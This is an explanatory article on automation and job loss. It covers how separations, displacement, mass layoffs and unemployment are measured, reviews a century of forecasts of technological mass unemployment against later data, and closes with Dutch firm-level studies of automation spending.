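# Automation and job loss: gradual displacement, mass layoffs and the forecasts of mass unemployment

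## What counts as displacement, a mass layoff and mass unemployment

Automation is the replacement of human work with work done by machines, such as industrial robots, self-service checkouts or software that answers customers. When a firm automates, some of its workers may lose their jobs, and for nearly a century economists and other writers have forecast that such losses would add up to mass unemployment. Other economists follow individual workers through official records after an employer automates, closes a plant or dismisses a large part of its staff.

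The two kinds of research are hard to compare because "job loss" has several meanings. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone, and a country can lose millions of jobs in three months while total employment rises.

### Separations and displacement

A separation is any end of a job at a given employer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the *Data Definitions* for its monthly survey of employers, divides separations by who ended the job. Quits are voluntary departures. Layoffs and discharges are departures that the employer initiates, including eliminated positions, firings for cause, the end of seasonal jobs and unpaid suspensions of more than seven days. Other separations include retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to other sites. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts US separations in September 2026 at 5.3 million, including 3.4 million quits and 1.6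 million layoffs and discharges. Employers made 5.4 million hires that month.

Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work that the person did. It can fall under more than one of the categories above. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) uses a household survey about the three previous calendar years. The survey defines a displaced worker as someone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished the position or shift. This definition includes a worker who resigns on hearing that the plant will close, even if the employer records a quit, but excludes a worker fired for poor performance.

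The count depends heavily on the term used. At September's pace, the employer survey would count about 19 million layoffs and discharges in a year. The household survey found 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025, or roughly 2.5 million a year. Firings, seasonal jobs and temporary layoffs explain part of the gap. The employer survey also counts events rather than people, and the household survey relies on memories up to three years old. Neither survey records whether a machine took over the work.

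### One firm, three ways to shrink

Take an invented firm with 100 workers. In a normal year 12 of them quit or retire, and the firm hires 12 replacements. It then installs software that lets 90 people do the work of 100, and a year later it has 90 workers. It could have got there by any of these routes:

| Route | Quits and retirements | Layoffs | Hires | Staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
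| Layoffs | 12 | 10 | 12 | 90 |
| Extra attrition | 22 | 0 | 12 | 90 |
| Less hiring | 12 | 0 | 2 | 90 |

Attrition is the running down of staff through departures that the employer does not order. It might rise because the firm offers early retirement, or because everyone in a department can tell that the department has no future. Some of the ten extra leavers are glad to go. Others leave before the firm can dismiss them, and it is reasonable to call them displaced whatever the paperwork says. When the firm hires less, nobody on its staff loses a job. Ten outsiders miss an offer that they would otherwise have had, and their names appear nowhere in the firm's records. (A firm that promises to shrink "by attrition" may mean either of the last two routes.)

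Layoffs, extra attrition and less hiring would look identical in staff totals. Records of who left, but not why, would show 22 departures under both layoffs and extra attrition, and nothing unusual under less hiring. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Automation*, a guide for policymakers, had Dutch records of this second kind. They found that more workers left firms that automated, gradually over several years, but could not tell whether the firms had laid them off or they had chosen to leave.

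### Unemployment and non-employment

Not everyone who loses a job counts as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines unemployed people as those who have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and are available for work. People who expect to be recalled from a temporary layoff also count. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the labour force, which is made up of the employed and the unemployed. Anyone else without a job, such as a person who is not looking for one, is outside the labour force.

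Non-employment is broader than unemployment because it includes all time without a job, whether or not the person is looking for one. It suits studies based on payroll records, which show when wages stop but not what the person does next. A 60-year-old who retires early because her job has disappeared adds to non-employment but may never be counted as unemployed.

Recent US figures show how much the measures can differ. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent, or 6.9 million people, in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A further 5.5 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, and counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7 percent. The fall in unemployment did not come from a rise in employment. Over the year, the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000, while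 the number outside the labour force grew by 2.2 million (new population estimates each January make such comparisons somewhat less exact). The share of the population with a job, 59.3 percent in November 2026, is a useful second measure, although an ageing population also lowers it.

### Gross losses, net losses and low unemployment

Gross job loss counts the jobs that disappear, and net job loss subtracts the jobs that employers create elsewhere. Between December 2025 and March 2026, private workplaces that shrank or closed lost 7.3 million jobs, or 5.5 percent of private employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). Workplaces that grew or opened added 7.4 million, for a net gain of 88,000. Gross losses reach seven million in an ordinary quarter, so a forecast that some technology will eliminate that many American jobs can sound more catastrophic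 than it is.

A firm can lose jobs without displacing any workers. All three routes in the invented firm produce a gross loss of ten jobs, but one of them displaces no workers.

Unemployment can stay low even when many workers are displaced, because most of them do not stay unemployed. The number unemployed at any moment roughly equals the number who lose their jobs each year multiplied by their average search time in years. If 2.5 million workers are displaced in a year and each searches for three months, about 600,000 are unemployed at any moment, less than 0.4 percent of a US labour force of some 171 million. If both the yearly number and the search time double, unemployment from this source quadruples. For a forecast of mass unemployment to come true, the yearly number, the search time or both would have to rise much more than that.

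In its survey of displaced workers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 67.6 percent of the 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025 were working again in January 2026, 19.3 percent were unemployed and 13.1 percent were outside the labour force. The unemployed group was about 1.4 million people, so three years of displacement from all causes, including automation, accounted for less than one percentage point of the unemployment rate. Unemployment doesn't capture all the harm to these workers, since some had spent months without pay and some had taken worse-paid jobs. Economists use the term wage scarring for a lasting fall in a person's rate of pay after a job loss.

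Mass unemployment has no agreed threshold. Most people who use the phrase mean a shortage of jobs that lasts longer than a bad year and affects a whole economy rather than one declining industry. Technological unemployment is the kind that arises because machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it.

### When a layoff is a mass layoff

Economists who study mass layoffs usually look at firms that lose at least 30 percent of their workforce in a short time. They set the threshold this high because when so many workers leave together, the cause is more likely to be the firm's circumstances than each worker's performance or wishes. Lawmakers wanted to give workers and local authorities warning, and their thresholds are often much lower.

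In the United States, the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. A mass layoff is a loss of jobs at a single site within 30 days that affects 500 or more employees, or 50 or more if they make up at least 33 percent of the staff. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, in which 50 or more employees lose their jobs. Part-time employees, voluntary departures, retirements and discharges for cause do not count towards any of these numbers. Smaller job losses within 90 days are counted together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

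European Union law uses the term "collective redundancies" for dismissals made for reasons unrelated to the individual worker. *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998) lets each member state choose between two thresholds. The first is at least 10 dismissals within 30 days in a workplace of 21 to 99 workers, 10 percent of the staff in a workplace of 100 to 299, or 30 dismissals in a larger one. The second is 20 dismissals within 90 days in a workplace of any size. An employer who plans enough dismissals to meet the threshold must consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority.

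Applied to a firm with a single site and no part-time staff, the rules give these minimum numbers of job losses:

| Staff | Research convention (30 percent) | US law (30 days) | EU law (30-day test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 330 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 30 |

An employer that dismisses 600 of the 10,000 workers at a site within a month has carried out a mass layoff under US law and a collective redundancy under EU law. That is 6 percent of the site's staff, well below the 30 percent threshold conventionally used in research. Studies of layoffs that meet the research threshold have found lasting damage to workers' pay, but those findings may not apply to every layoff that prompts a legal notice or a headline. A cut in hiring, however large, meets none of these thresholds.

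### How an event study isolates the effect of automation

When records do not give the reason for a departure, researchers have to infer how many workers automation displaced, usually through an event study with a comparison group. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses this method for the Netherlands. It defines an automation event as a year in which automation spending is at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs. A firm that normally spends 1 percent of its costs on automation would have to spend at least 3 percent. If a firm had several such years, the study uses the one with the largest increase.

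They then followed incumbent workers, who had been at the firm for at least three years before the event. These workers had a settled job to lose, and the firm probably hadn't hired them with the new machines in mind. The researchers called the year of each firm's event year zero so that they could line up workers whose firms automated at different times. They compared these workers with similar incumbents at firms that had their own event at least five years later. For a firm that automated in 2003, this meant firms that automated in 2008 or after. Firms that never had an event would have made a poor comparison because their employment was already on a different path.

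The calculation itself is a pair of subtractions. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers at automating firms earn 40,000 euros on average in the year before the event and 39,900 in the year after. Workers in the comparison group earn 38,000 and 38,700 in the same two years. Anyone who looked only at the automating firms would put the loss at 100 euros. Anyone who looked only at the later year would conclude that automation had left workers 1,200 euros ahead. The event study compares the two changes:

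(39,900 − 40,000) − (38,700 − 38,000) = −800 euros

The estimated cost is 800 euros per worker, or 2 percent of earlier earnings, mostly from pay increases that workers did not receive.

Some studies measure displacement as the excess of departures from automating firms over those from comparison firms. If 90 of every 1,000 incumbent workers leave automating firms in a year and 70 of every 1,000 leave comparison firms, researchers attribute 20 departures per 1,000 workers to automation. They cannot identify those 20 workers or tell how many of them quit.

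The estimate is valid only if, without the event, the two groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so beforehand. Bessen and colleagues also matched workers by sector and previous pay, and tested whether their results held without firms that went through takeovers or restructuring at the same time. No test can confirm the assumption for the years after the event. The method also misses whatever affects both groups equally, such as a general slump in hiring. If automating firms take customers from firms in the comparison group, workers in both groups suffer and the method underestimates the damage.

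### The strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

In their guide for policymakers, Bessen and colleagues distinguish two claims that are both often called mass unemployment. The strong form holds that automation causes the firms or industries that adopt it to employ fewer people than before, as when a firm of 100 workers ends up with 90. The weak form holds only that employment there grows more slowly than it would have without automation. A firm that expands from 100 workers to 105, but would otherwise have reached 110, fits the weak form but not the strong one. Staff totals are mostly enough to test the strong form. Testing the weak form requires an estimate of what employment would have been without automation, which nobody can observe, so the result depends on how good the comparison group is.

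On the evidence available in 2020, Bessen and colleagues rejected the strong form, mainly because automating firms tended to grow faster than others. They also found little support for the weak form in the studies they reviewed. Their rejection of the strong form is less secure than it sounds, because firms that automate may have been thriving anyway. When the same researchers looked only at automating firms, employment growth seemed to slow after automation, and employment even seemed to contract.

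Both forms concern firms and industries, not unemployment in a whole country. The strong form could be true of an industry even if all its former workers find jobs elsewhere. It could also be false of every automating firm while the industry as a whole loses jobs, if those firms grow at the expense of rivals that shrink. Mass unemployment follows from either form only if the people who lose jobs, or who are never hired, also remain without other work for a long time.

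## The forecasts of mass unemployment and what happened by their dates

Few of the best-known forecasters predicted mass unemployment by a given date and turned out wrong. Some gave no date or only asked questions, and others predicted something else, such as shorter working hours. Writers who doubt that machines will cause mass unemployment often point to a century of failed forecasts, but these cases don't support their argument.

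### A Secretary of Labor's questions in 1927

In 1927 the US Secretary of Labor, James J. Davis, observed that new industries had always absorbed the workers whom machines displaced, but added that the country had lately been developing machines faster than industries. He asked whether automatic machinery would bring "chronic and increasing unemployment" and "a permanent jobless class". Atkinson (2016), in *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won't kill jobs*, found the passage in a 1965 issue of the *Monthly Labor Review*, the journal of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and used it as an early example of a fear that has always proved misplaced. But Davis was asking questions and gave no date, so it is hard to say that he was wrong.

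His forecast would have looked correct six years later, in 1933, when about a quarter of the US labour force was out of work. But most economists blame a collapse of banking and spending, not the machinery he had warned about. The jobless also did not become a permanent class, because unemployment almost vanished during the Second World War.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written in the first year of that depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes told his readers that they would hear a great deal about a new disease, technological unemployment. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and devoted most of the essay to what would come after it, but people often count him among those who predicted mass unemployment because of this warning.

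Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. Most people would still want some work to do, he thought, and they could share out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. This was a forecast of leisure, spread across the whole population. (He also suggested that people might soon manage all farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort, but this concerned only those industries.)

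His income forecast has done well. By the reckoning of Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, US output per head was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Growth of that size over a century works out at about 2.1 percent a year. On such a path, output per head in 1977, 47 years after the essay, would be 8 to the power of 0.47, or about 2.66 times its starting level. Americans were then working about 39 hours a week. If 39 hours produced 2.66 times the income of 1930, the income of 1930 took

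39 ÷ 2.66 ≈ 14.7 hours a week.

By 1977, then, Americans could have had the average income of 1930 for about fifteen hours' work a week, and by 2030 they would need about five. The calculation smooths out the Depression, the war and later recessions, and assumes the same share of the population had jobs in both years, so the true date could be several years earlier or later.

The full-time working week in the United States fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. It kept falling at nearly the same pace until 1970, when it was just under 39 hours, and then stopped. Friedman puts it at 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980. Even if the earlier decline of about two hours a decade had continued, the week would still be around 27 hours in 2030.

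Friedman's main explanation is that the typical family did not receive its share of the growth. Median family income, after inflation, grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973 and by only 0.3 percent a year after that. The workweek stopped shrinking in the same decade that family incomes stalled, which fits his account. Slow income growth cannot be the only reason, because families in 1973 were already far richer than those of 1930 and most of them still worked full time. Friedman also points to habit and the wish to keep up with other people's spending.

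Some of the leisure that Keynes forecast came in retirement instead of a shorter working week. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that the hours of leisure and home production a person in the United Kingdom could expect over a lifetime rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011, because people lived longer and had longer retirements. The increase was rather more than Keynes would have expected, but Crafts still concludes that the fifteen-hour week will not arrive by 2030.

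The labour needed for a given standard of living fell by about two-thirds in 47 years, yet most adults went on working full time. A forecaster in 1930 who knew exactly how productive machines would become, but assumed that people would want no more than they already had, would have predicted a huge surplus of workers.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

After the Korean War ended in 1953, US unemployment rose gradually from about 3 percent and was higher at the peak of each business cycle than at the previous peak. Many people blamed computers and automatic factories. In January 1962, President John F. Kennedy called automation a problem "as important as any we face" in his *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*.

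A month later a reporter told him that the Labor Department estimated machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the country would need 25,000 new jobs every week for ten years for displaced workers and people entering the labour market. He said the major domestic challenge of the sixties was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men. In the same answer he said that a growing economy could absorb the 1.8 million, although industries such as steel and coal might suffer. Writers who quote only the sentence about the challenge make it sound like a prediction of mass unemployment.

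His figures do not fit together well. At 25,000 a week, the country would gain 1.3 million jobs a year, fewer than the number of workers machines were supposedly displacing, even before counting school-leavers who needed work. One number may have been gross and the other net, but neither man explained the discrepancy. The answer proved correct as a conditional forecast, since the economy grew and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in the late 1960s.

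In March 1964, a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), as they called themselves, argued that "cybernation", the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine, would give the country almost unlimited productive capacity and require less and less human labour.

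"The Triple Revolution" (1964) based its case on recent figures as well as on what machines might do. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent so far in the sixties. The paper estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count of four million, which left out many who had stopped looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry with only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". It predicted "no significant job creation" in the private sector "in coming years" if automation spread through services as many experts expected. It argued that a permanent class of poor and jobless people was already forming, and urged the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

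These claims were specific enough to test, and they soon proved wrong. Private employers added roughly nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The signatories had warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the government did not adopt policies like theirs. Such policies cannot explain the job growth, because Congress cut taxes and did not guarantee anyone an income. Their point about hidden unemployment was sounder and still applies to the official rate, but it does not make the forecast right, because employment itself grew so much.

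Congress had by then set up a commission of its own. The chairman, Howard Bowen, was a university president, and the other members included the trade union leader Walter Reuther, the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr., and the economist Robert Solow. They considered the view that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete, and rejected it in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Output per hour worked in the private economy had risen by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. They thought that this was a real acceleration but not a break with the past. (Without agriculture the later figure was only 2.5 percent.)

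The commission's account of unemployment is a piece of bookkeeping. Unemployment falls only if

growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − decline in hours per worker.

Between 1953 and 1960 the labour force grew faster than before, while output growth fell from 5.2 to 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. From the end of 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 percent, although automation continued without pause. The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Who lost a job and where depended on technology, while total spending determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

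The fall in unemployment is good evidence against the pessimistic 1964 memorandum. The bookkeeping alone could not have settled the question in advance, because it is true by definition and leaves open whether governments can always make spending grow fast enough. The 1966 commission was more optimistic, but it limited its outlook to ten years and did not think the problem would solve itself. It recommended a floor under family incomes, which put it fairly close to the memorandum on that subject, and public jobs for people whom nobody else would hire.

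### Leontief's horses and Rifkin's end of work

Economists revived the worry in the early 1980s. In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief suggested that technology was changing so fast that many workers would be unable to adjust and would become obsolete, like horses after the arrival of the car. The economist Kenneth Rogoff recalls the comparison in Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, and replies that market economies have so far absorbed such changes remarkably well. The National Academies took the opposite view to Leontief at the time, arguing that the United States would have to adopt new technology rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s for employment and wages to grow, because it now faced much more foreign competition.

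Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economics and technology, went further in *The End of Work* (1995). He expected software to bring civilisation ever closer to a world almost without workers, in which a small technical elite would prosper while most other people lost their place in the market economy. He did not say when this would happen.

Both men can still claim that they will be proved right, but their forecasts have done poorly so far. Brookings' *Automation won't bring an apocalypse* counts 54 million net new jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2016, and a rise in the number of jobs per worker. The same researchers say that computers and robots did serious damage in those years, helping to displace millions of people from routine factory and clerical jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Many of those people moved into low-paid services. Leontief was partly right about what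 happened to particular workers, but he has so far been wrong about the total number of jobs.

### What Frey and Osborne's 47 percent measured

The most quoted number in the debate comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. It estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Newspapers soon reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

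Frey and Osborne had asked a narrower question, which was whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the main tasks of an occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they judged this for 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on descriptions of each occupation, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it required. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability that machines could do the work. The 47 percent was the share of jobs in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

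A score of 90 percent for an occupation means that, according to the model, machines very probably could do it, not that 90 percent of the people in it will lose their jobs. Whether employers buy the machines depends on wages, prices, regulation and customers, and Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Their figure measures exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work a technology could do.

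Even official statisticians have confused jobs at risk with predicted job losses. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a check of occupations that writers on automation had cited as being in danger. The article first describes the 47 percent correctly, as jobs at risk, but later calls it a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent. The check is still useful because many of the writers who cited these occupations did expect large losses soon.

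The study covered 27 occupations, from truck drivers and cashiers to lawyers and surgeons, which together made up about a fifth of US jobs. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, a little faster than the 6.6 percent for all occupations. Employment grew by 13.9 percent in the occupations where robots and AI were likely to be the main technological threat and older computing had little influence. It grew by only 2.7 percent in those where websites, office software and other older technologies were also at work.

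The bureau had published projections for the same decade in advance, so its own forecasts can also face a test:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Cashiers | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −6.3% | −28.3% |
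| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the occupations said to be at risk | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% |

The projection for the whole group was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Frey and Osborne had complained that the bureau's projections lag behind technology, and the figures for programmers and telemarketers partly support this. But the bureau attributes most of the fall in programming to work moving abroad, and most of the fall in telemarketing to caller ID and do-not-call lists. Some programmers may also have changed job title, since jobs for applications software engineers rose from 515,000 to 944,000 over the same ten years.

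A loss of 47 percent would be unusual compared with the longer record from 1999 to 2018. In that period, only about 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. About 80 occupations, including typists, telephone operators and sewing machine operators, lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the whole period. Their combined loss of 4.4 million jobs equaled 3.8 percent of employment in 1999.

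The results could still be worse later. The actual figures stop in 2019, before employers began to use generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The bureau tested examples chosen by other writers, not Frey and Osborne's full ranking. It also counted jobs rather than tracking individual workers, so an occupation could grow even as people with newer skills replaced many of its workers.

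Experts outside the bureau were also divided. In a Pew Research Center survey that Atkinson cites, nearly half of 1,896 experts expected technology to destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. Nobody can check that prediction directly, because no statistical office counts the jobs that technology creates. But a large net loss would have been hard to miss in the US unemployment rate, which was 4.5 percent in November 2025.

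### Two forecasts that run to 2030

In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* that automation could displace 400 million workers worldwide by 2030 if firms adopted it at a moderate pace, and 800 million if they adopted it quickly. Between 75 million and 375 million of these workers might have to move to a different kind of occupation.

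Headlines about 800 million lost jobs reported gross losses and omitted that McKinsey's researchers thought enough new jobs could appear to offset them if economies grew and invested sufficiently. Spread over the 14 years from 2016, a loss of 400 million jobs is about 29 million workers a year, or less than 1 percent of a world labour force of roughly 3.5 billion. The faster case of 800 million comes to about 1.6 percent a year. In the United States, displacement from all causes ran at about 1.5 percent of the labour force a year from 2023 through 2025. Losses on the scale McKinsey projected would therefore add a heavy burden to displacement from other causes, but would not necessarily produce mass unemployment. The forecast may never be properly checked, because no worldwide survey counts displaced workers and records whether automation was the cause.

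A more recent McKinsey projection is smaller and has a later date. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The middle of that range is about 7 percent of current employees.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much starker forecast in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The first year ended in May 2026 with no sign of either, and the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November. The forecast period runs until May 2030.

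The unemployment half of his forecast can be tested. In a labour force of 171 million, a rate of 10 percent means 17.1 million unemployed people, about 10 million more than in November 2026. Unemployment would have to rise by nearly a quarter of a million people a month to reach that level in the remaining three and a half years. Displacement could produce the extra 10 million if it ran at four times its recent rate of 2.5 million a year and each displaced worker took a full year to find a job. Young people who never find a first job would add to the total as long as they kept looking.

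Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to judge, because no official series counts them. A 10 percent unemployment rate also wouldn't prove him right about the cause, since unemployment could reach that level for other reasons, as with Davis's 1927 forecast. US unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009, after a financial crisis, and almost 15 percent in April 2020, at the start of a pandemic.

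Amodei has since described a gentler possibility, in which AI does 90 percent of a job and everyone does the remaining 10 percent. Lichtenberg presents this alongside the view of the political writer Richard Hanania, who finds it very hard to see any movement towards the original forecast. Hanania's view is a fair reading of the unemployment rate, but the rate would be slow to show a change that consisted mainly of firms not advertising jobs.

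### How many of the forecasts have failed

Sorted by what their authors committed themselves to, the nine look like this:

| Forecast | Predicted lasting mass unemployment? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 1927 | Asked whether it would come | None | Too vague to test |
| Keynes, 1930 | No, predicted a fifteen-hour week | 2030 | Failing on hours, on course on income |
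| Kennedy, 1962 | No, if the economy grew | About 1972 | Held up |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964 | Yes | "Coming years" | Failed |
| Leontief, 1983 | Yes, for many workers | None | Too vague to test |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Yes | None | Too vague to test |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | No, measured exposure | About 2023 to 2033 | Not a forecast of job losses |
| McKinsey, 2017 | No, estimated gross losses | 2030 | Still open |
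| Amodei, 2025 | Yes, as a possibility | May 2030 | Still open |

Of the nine cases, only the 1964 memorandum is a clear forecast of lasting mass unemployment whose period has passed. Leontief and Rifkin made their predictions decades ago, and it is reasonable to count the job growth since then against them, but neither gave a year by which his prediction could be judged wrong. The nine are famous cases, not a random sample, and a search through old newspapers would no doubt turn up more failures. Even so, far fewer of the predictions people cite have been refuted than is commonly believed.

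### What past failures imply for the next forecast

The history of employment is better evidence. Rogoff points out in his essay for Project Syndicate that two centuries of invention have produced no sharply rising trend in unemployment. It is unclear how well that history predicts the next decade.

The record of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because lasting mass unemployment would need to happen only once, and every forecast that set an earlier date would fail whether or not it eventually happened. Suppose, with invented odds, that somebody in 1926 thought it as likely that machines would never cause lasting mass unemployment as that they would cause it once in the next 200 years, with every year equally likely. A century without it was certain under the first idea and had a 50 percent chance under the second, so the probability of the second idea drops from one half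 to one third.

But if the second idea is true, the event must now fall in the remaining 100 years, which gives it a 10 percent chance of happening in the next ten. The second idea now has a one-in-three chance of being true, so the overall chance for the next ten years is 3.3 percent. In 1926 the idea had a one-in-two chance of being true and the event would have had a 5 percent chance of happening in the following ten years, for an overall chance of 2.5 percent. A hundred years without the catastrophe have made it less likely overall but slightly more likely in the coming decade. Other starting assumptions would give other numbers, and the example only shows that a long record of safety need not make the near future safer.

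The same record is strong evidence against the view that the danger has been close all along. If each decade had carried a 50% chance of lasting mass unemployment, the chance of ten decades passing without it would be about one in a thousand.

Past failures also count against a particular way of reasoning. The signatories of 1964 concluded that there would soon be too little work because machines could produce more with fewer people. Keynes's arithmetic shows how badly that inference can mislead, since people went on wanting more than they had in 1930. Anyone who makes it again has to explain why the new demand and new kinds of work that kept earlier generations employed will not appear this time, or not fast enough. The earlier mistakes do not refute a forecaster who can explain this well, because the earlier forecasters never addressed the question.

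The best-known reason to distrust the historical record comes from a review of the 1966 commission's report, published in The New York Review of Books that December. The reviewer imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had grown for as long as anyone could remember, and it reached 20 million in 1910. Their working hours were getting shorter and their rations larger. The horses' experts would have projected more of the same, and might even have foreseen a growing share of jobs in agriculture. Trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of government spending on oats could have saved their jobs.

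The fable shows that a long upward trend in employment can end, but not that it will end for people. Horses had little to offer except muscle, so most had no other work once engines supplied muscle more cheaply. People who lost physical work could turn to work that needed judgement, speech or care. Leontief and his critics disagree about whether machines will leave enough of that work for people to do at a living wage. The record from a period when machines could not do most of that work is weak evidence about a period when they can.

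People also vote, and some own shares. The reviewer thought that a democracy would never let its citizens be displaced as horses were, and that the real dispute would be over how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines. Politics also makes forecasts harder to judge, because a reasonable warning may prove false if it leads a government to act. Worry about automation in the early 1960s was one reason Congress appointed its commission, and the commission credited tax cuts with much of the fall in unemployment.

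Optimists can also overreach. Atkinson predicts that US unemployment and labour force participation in 2040 will be much the same as in 2016, largely because earlier fears of mass unemployment did not come true. Rogoff also expected no massive rise in unemployment over the next few decades, but he warned against assuming that the next two centuries will be like the last two. Rogoff's position is more defensible, though Atkinson gives a date when his forecast can be checked.

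Some of the newest forecasts again give no date. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, who think that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition, acknowledged in November 2026 that the layoffs many people had feared for that year had not happened. They now expect one more year of little hiring and few layoffs, with larger effects from AI in "subsequent years".

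## Following workers at Dutch firms that automate

In the Netherlands, researchers have followed workers at individual firms that automated, whereas forecasts of mass unemployment are about whole economies. Bessen and colleagues estimated in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* (2025) that workers with at least three years at a firm lost a total of about 9 percent of one year's pay over the five years after it automated. They attributed the loss to fewer days of work. Automation also led more of these workers to leave, but they left over several years, whereas in a mass layoff a large part of the staff goes at once.

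Bessen and his three colleagues circulated several versions of the study from 2019 onwards, and some results changed between versions. They received funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Dutch foundation Instituut Gak.

### What Dutch firms record as automation costs

Each year Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, surveys every private firm outside finance with more than 50 employees, along with a sample of smaller ones. Firms must answer by law, and one question covers automation costs, an official bookkeeping entry for what a firm pays outside specialists to automate its work. In the July 2020 version of their paper, Bessen and colleagues used the answers of 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016. These firms employed about 5 million people in an average year, and official records show where each person worked on any given day, what they earned and whether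 they drew benefits.

Firms mostly spent small sums on automation. The average was 0.44 percent of a firm's other costs, or about 1,000 euros per worker a year, and the figure was zero in almost a third of the annual returns. The researchers learned from firms and their suppliers that the money went on such things as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The automation entry includes custom software but not licences for standard packages (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, *Automatic Reaction*, September 2019 version).

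Automation costs are a much broader measure than a count of industrial robots. Researchers elsewhere have often identified automating firms by their imports of robots and similar machines, but fewer than 10 percent of the Dutch firms imported any. The two measures agree to some extent, since firms that imported such machines also tended to report higher automation costs.

The disadvantage is that nobody can tell which technology a firm bought. An average across checkouts, warehouse equipment and customer-service software could hide heavy losses from one and none from another. Results by sector are only a rough guide. In the July 2020 version, workers lost about 1.8 percent of their pay a year in manufacturing and 4 percent in wholesale and retail, a difference that could be due to chance. In hotels and restaurants they lost nothing. The entry also leaves out automation that a firm's own staff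 built.

### How the researchers identified an automation event

A firm counts as automating in a year when its spending jumps. For firm j and year τ, the condition is

AC(j, τ) ÷ TC(j) ≥ 3 × AC(j, other years) ÷ TC(j)

AC stands for automation costs, which are averaged on the right-hand side over all the firm's other years. TC is the firm's average total cost over the whole period, excluding automation costs.

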